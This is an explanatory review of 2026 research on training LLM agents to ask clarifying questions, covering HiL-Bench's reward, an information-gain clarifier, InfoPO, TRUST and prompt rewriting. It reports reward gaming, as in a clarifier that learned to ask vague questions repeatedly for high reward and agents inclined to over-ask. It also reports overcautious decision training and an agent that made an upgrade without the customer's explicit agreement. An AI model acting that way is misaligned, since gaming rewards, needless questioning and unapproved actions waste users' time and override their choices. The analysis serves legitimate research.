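Asking about everything doesn't pay, and the agent can't collect twice for the same gap. A moderate excess does pay, however. With four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a miss costs 0.1, so a question with probability *p* of hitting a gap raises the expected reward when

*p* × 0.55 > (1 − *p*) × 0.1

which means whenever *p* is above about 15%. The agent with twelve questions therefore earns more than the one with two good ones, although Ask-F1 ranks them the other way round. That ranking is defensible on HiL-Bench, where missing a single gap means failing the task. A real user might have left by the eighth pointless question. The reward also charges nothing for a relevant question, which takes the user's time too.

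A worse problem is that every training task has three to five gaps. An agent could learn that there is always something to ask, and that would raise its score on the 30 test tasks.

### Gains and transfer

*HiL-Bench* (2026), a project summary by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, reports that Ask-F1 rose after training by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The share of tasks passed also rose, even though the reward gave no credit for finishing a task. This is good evidence that better questions led to better work, though with 30 test tasks, a single task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

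The model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and the one trained only on software tasks asked better questions on database tasks. Each improved less on the other kind of task than on its own. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the models learned to detect uncertainty they couldn't resolve. But the models may have learned only what the two kinds of task have in common: the same ask tool, about four gaps per task, and a higher reward for narrow questions than for broad ones. Learning that would also help them do better on both.

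Commercial models have improved a great deal on the same benchmark. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% in early December 2026, measured by pass@3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 4%. The best scores are close to what the models of April 2026 achieved when given every fact. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from training models to ask, because newer models are also better at the tasks themselves, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, and the leaderboard's system prompt tells the agent to use `ask_human` for information it can't otherwise resolve.

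### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

The HiL-Bench reward requires a list of every gap. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, need only a description of what the user really wants. They trained a small separate model, the clarifier, which reads the conversation after each tool call and either stays silent or asks the user one question. The main agent stays as it was. The reward for a question *Q* with answer *A* is

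*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

where *x* is the conversation so far, *G* is the text of the user's true goal, *L* is its length in tokens, and P is the probability the clarifier gives to that text. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal easier to predict, and zero if the clarifier doesn't ask.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay the difference with a gift card, but she hasn't mentioned the gift card. If the clarifier asks whether she still wants the grey ones, she repeats herself, and the average log-probability of the goal's tokens falls from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of about −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she gives the card number and the average rises to −2.62, a reward of 0.65. That reward means each token of the goal has become about 1.9 times as likely on average (*e*^0.65).

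The clarifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was trained on shop conversations from τ-bench. The table shows the share of new tasks that a Qwen3-8B agent completed with each clarifier.

| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
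| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user explains everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one and did better, but there was little to gain from asking. The last row shows that this agent failed more than 80% of the tasks even with the full request, so most of its failures had nothing to do with missing information. The airline set has 50 tasks, so a 3-point difference is one or two tasks.

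The result looks firmer across five agents, whose average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with only 0.3 extra steps per task. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest shop agent without a clarifier, the trained clarifier and an untrained 8-billion-parameter one led to nearly the same overall success (39.7% and 39.6%), but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task instead of 2.7.

In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers rewarded only the first term of the formula, without subtracting the second, and average success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. This is puzzling because removing the second term should make no difference, unless the program scored silence in some other way. The training method samples several questions for the same conversation and favours those with above-average rewards, and the second term is the same for all of them. Part of the 5-point drop may be noise.

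Because the clarifier asks questions only after a tool call, its questions can also come too late. In one airline conversation, a customer who wanted a cabin upgrade had a $600 limit, but it was unclear whether this covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked about the budget only after the agent had made the upgrade without the customer's explicit agreement.

### Rewarding answers that change the next step

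Kong and colleagues do without the user's true goal. Their method, InfoPO, rewards a turn if the reply changes what the agent does next:

*r* = (1/*L*) × [log π(*a*′ | *h*, *o*) − log π(*a*′ | *h*, ∅)]

Here *h* is the conversation, *o* is the reply, *a*′ is the action the agent took after it, *L* is the length of that action in tokens, and π is the probability the agent gives to the action. For the second term, the program replaces the reply with "No information found" and recalculates. Suppose the airline's customer answers "evening" and the agent books the 19:40 flight. If the average token of that call has a probability of 0.9 with the answer and 0.45 without it, the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the agent had asked "Is it all right if I help you with that?", the answer would not have changed the probability of the call, and the reward would be about zero. Tool results count as replies too,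 so a useful lookup is rewarded as much as a useful question.

Kong and colleagues also prove a lower limit. If the user could want any of *M* things with equal probability, an agent that succeeds with probability 1 − *δ* must collect a total reward of at least

log *M* − *h*(*δ*) − *δ* log(*M* − 1)

on average, where *h*(*δ*) = −*δ* log *δ* − (1 − *δ*) log(1 − *δ*). For three flights and a 90% success rate, that is about 0.70. The proof compares the real reply with the average over all possible replies, while the program uses a single placeholder, so the limit holds only approximately in practice.

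An agent can collect this much and still fail, since a reply that sends it to the wrong flight changes its next step as much as one that sends it to the right flight. InfoPO therefore adds the new reward to the usual one for the outcome:

advantage = outcome + *β* × *g* × information

Both terms measure how far an attempt is above or below the average for its task, *β* is a constant, and *g* is a weight that is largest when all attempts at the task had the same outcome. As outcomes start to differ, *g* shrinks and the outcome term comes to dominate.

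The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. In ColBench, the agent writes code after discussing the requirements with a simulated colleague.

| Test | Before training | Best other training method | InfoPO | InfoPO without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench, hidden tests passed | 24.2% | 45.7% | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 13.1% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 7.5% | 15.0% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
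| τ²-bench, telecom | 14.4% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 11.2% |

InfoPO clearly helped on ColBench. On τ²-bench it beat the best alternative by about one point, and the agents still failed more than 80% of the tasks. The information reward is nearly useless by itself, as the last column shows.

The trained agents learned to ask their most informative questions in the first few turns, though no rule required it. That fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that answers about the goal are most useful early on. The agents also didn't seem to exploit the reward with vague questions. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were general ones, such as an invitation to say more. General questions became much more common when the researchers fixed the weight *g* instead of letting it shrink.

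### Training all four choices

These methods teach an agent to gather information, whereas Zhou and colleagues train the whole choice between answering, calling a tool, asking and declining. When they used the ordinary approach, which rewards the model for each correct decision, the model's certainty became a less reliable sign that it was right. Before training, Qwen3-4B was usually less certain when it was wrong. Afterwards it was more often certain whether it was right or wrong, and the overlap between its certainty on right and wrong decisions rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. A developer who uses that certainty to decide when the agent should ask would lose much of the signal.

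Their method, TRUST, tries to preserve the difference:

*R* = format + answer + *c* × decision, with *c* = σ((PPL_wrong − PPL_right) / 0.1)

PPL is perplexity, which is 1 when the model is completely certain of its text and rises as certainty falls, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the perplexity is 1.1 for right decisions and 1.3 for wrong ones, *c* is 0.88, and swapping the two values makes it 0.12. The decision itself scores 3 if it is right, 2 if the model confuses answering with calling a tool or asking with declining, and 1 otherwise. The score of 2 is generous, since answering from memory when a tool call was right is one of the two failures the paper aims to reduce.

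With TRUST, the overlap stayed at 35.3%, and it isn't obvious why. The value of *c* is the same for every attempt at a task, so it changes how much the decision counts but doesn't single out confident mistakes.

The table compares the two kinds of training. ToolSandbox and BFCL-V4 are broader tests of tool use.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reward | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, correct choices | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
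| ToolSandbox, overall | 52.9% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| ToolSandbox, tasks with insufficient information | 90.8% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BFCL-V4, overall | 38.6% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| BFCL-V4, conversations with several requests | 52.0% | 22.8% | 49.6% |

The ordinary reward made the model too cautious. It became the best at recognising that information was missing, but much worse at everything else on ToolSandbox. A badly weighted reward for decisions can therefore make an agent hold back too much, just as a reward for outcomes can make one rush. TRUST avoided most of this decline, although the model was still slightly worse than before at long conversations.

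In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues added the method to training on whole conversations. A larger model read each conversation, picked at most two important turns and labelled the right choice at each. Adding these labels to the same training raised the score on ToolSandbox tasks with insufficient information from 55.6% to 90.7%, and the overall score from 61.2% to 68.3%. Labelling one or two decisions per conversation may therefore be enough, and it takes much less work than listing every gap by hand.

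### Rewriting the prompt instead

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* describes a method that leaves the model's weights alone and improves its prompt. The agent can question the user in ordinary text or generate a form, and the prompt advises it when to use which. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with a simulated user.
2. A language model reads the scores, the conversations, the full task descriptions and its own earlier edits, and proposes a change to the prompt.
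3. The agent attempts the same batch with the new prompt, and the program discards the change if the score doesn't improve.
4. The program tests a successful change on separate tasks, and saves the new prompt as the best so far only if it also wins there.

The agent learns written advice that is mostly about how to ask, with only a small part about whether to ask at all. The method optimized prompts only for task success, so it could have chosen ones that annoyed the user.

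Task success was at least as high as with the original prompt in all nine combinations of benchmark, agent and simulated user. In software repair, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.140 to 0.214. On τ²-bench, with GPT-5-mini as the agent and GPT-4o as the customer, the score rose from 0.405 to 0.430, but an agent that could only ask in text had already scored 0.425. In most of the nine cases, the agent with the original prompt had done worse with both channels for asking than with one, so some recovery was likely anyway.

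The same paper also tests for over-asking by putting the complete description of a software task in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose to 0.387, so better advice about asking had closed less than a third of the gap. The model still asked at least one question in 96% of these tasks. Qwen3-32B's share of tasks with a question fell from 73% to 17%, which is much closer to what a user would want.

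### What each method needs

| Method | What someone must label | Simulated user | Reward uses model probabilities | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench reward | Every gap and its answer | Yes | No | Database and software tasks |
| Information gain | The user's true goal | Yes | Yes | Shop and airline service |
| InfoPO | Only whether the task succeeded | Yes | Yes | Coding, customer service, preferences, games |
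| TRUST | The right choice at selected turns | No | Yes | Choice of action, general tool use |
| Prompt rewriting | The full task and whether it succeeded | Yes | No | Software, travel, customer service, web tasks |

An airline that uses GPT or Claude through an API can apply only the last method directly, because the others change a model's weights. It could still add a small clarifier of its own, as Deng and colleagues did, without changing the main agent. InfoPO needs the fewest labels, but recalculating the probabilities made training take about 1.6 times as long.

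The results don't show which method is best, because the teams used different models, tasks and simulated users. Even the results from the three teams that tested on versions of τ-bench aren't comparable. TRUST has the most relevant evidence for a developer worried about needless questions, because it reports results on When2Call, which includes complete requests where asking a question counts as an error. But a direct answer is never correct in When2Call, so the test can't show that the agent has learned when to answer directly.

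### Simulated users and real ones

All these methods except TRUST rely on a language model to play the user. Tang and colleagues found that real people left out the necessary correction far more often than a simulated user did. An agent trained with simulated users may therefore learn to ask questions that don't work on real people.

This happened to Deng and colleagues in an early version of their experiment. Their simulated user responded to questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon learned to earn high rewards by asking vague questions over and over.

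They solved this by training the clarifier with a stricter user, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all", and then testing it with the ordinary cooperative one. The `ask_human` tool is stricter still. But a strict user isn't realistic. A customer who hears "Is there anything else I should know?" may well mention the second booking, and this training teaches the agent never to ask that question.

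Another reply is to change the simulated user after training. Kong and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user and tested with the stronger GPT-4.1. Scores hardly changed on one benchmark, rose slightly on ColBench, and rose from 17.3% to 21.5% on τ²-bench, so the agent hadn't just learned one model's quirks. But if a more competent user can raise the agent's scores, a confused or impatient one could lower them.

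TRUST avoids the problem by training on labelled decisions, but a question then counts as right if it matches the label, and nothing in the training reflects whether a person would answer it. None of the five papers tests its trained agent with real people.

Real customers also leave some questions unanswered, so an agent trained with a simulated user who always replies will ask too often. A developer could partly correct for this by making the simulated user ignore questions, or misremember the answer, as often as real customers do in the company's logs.
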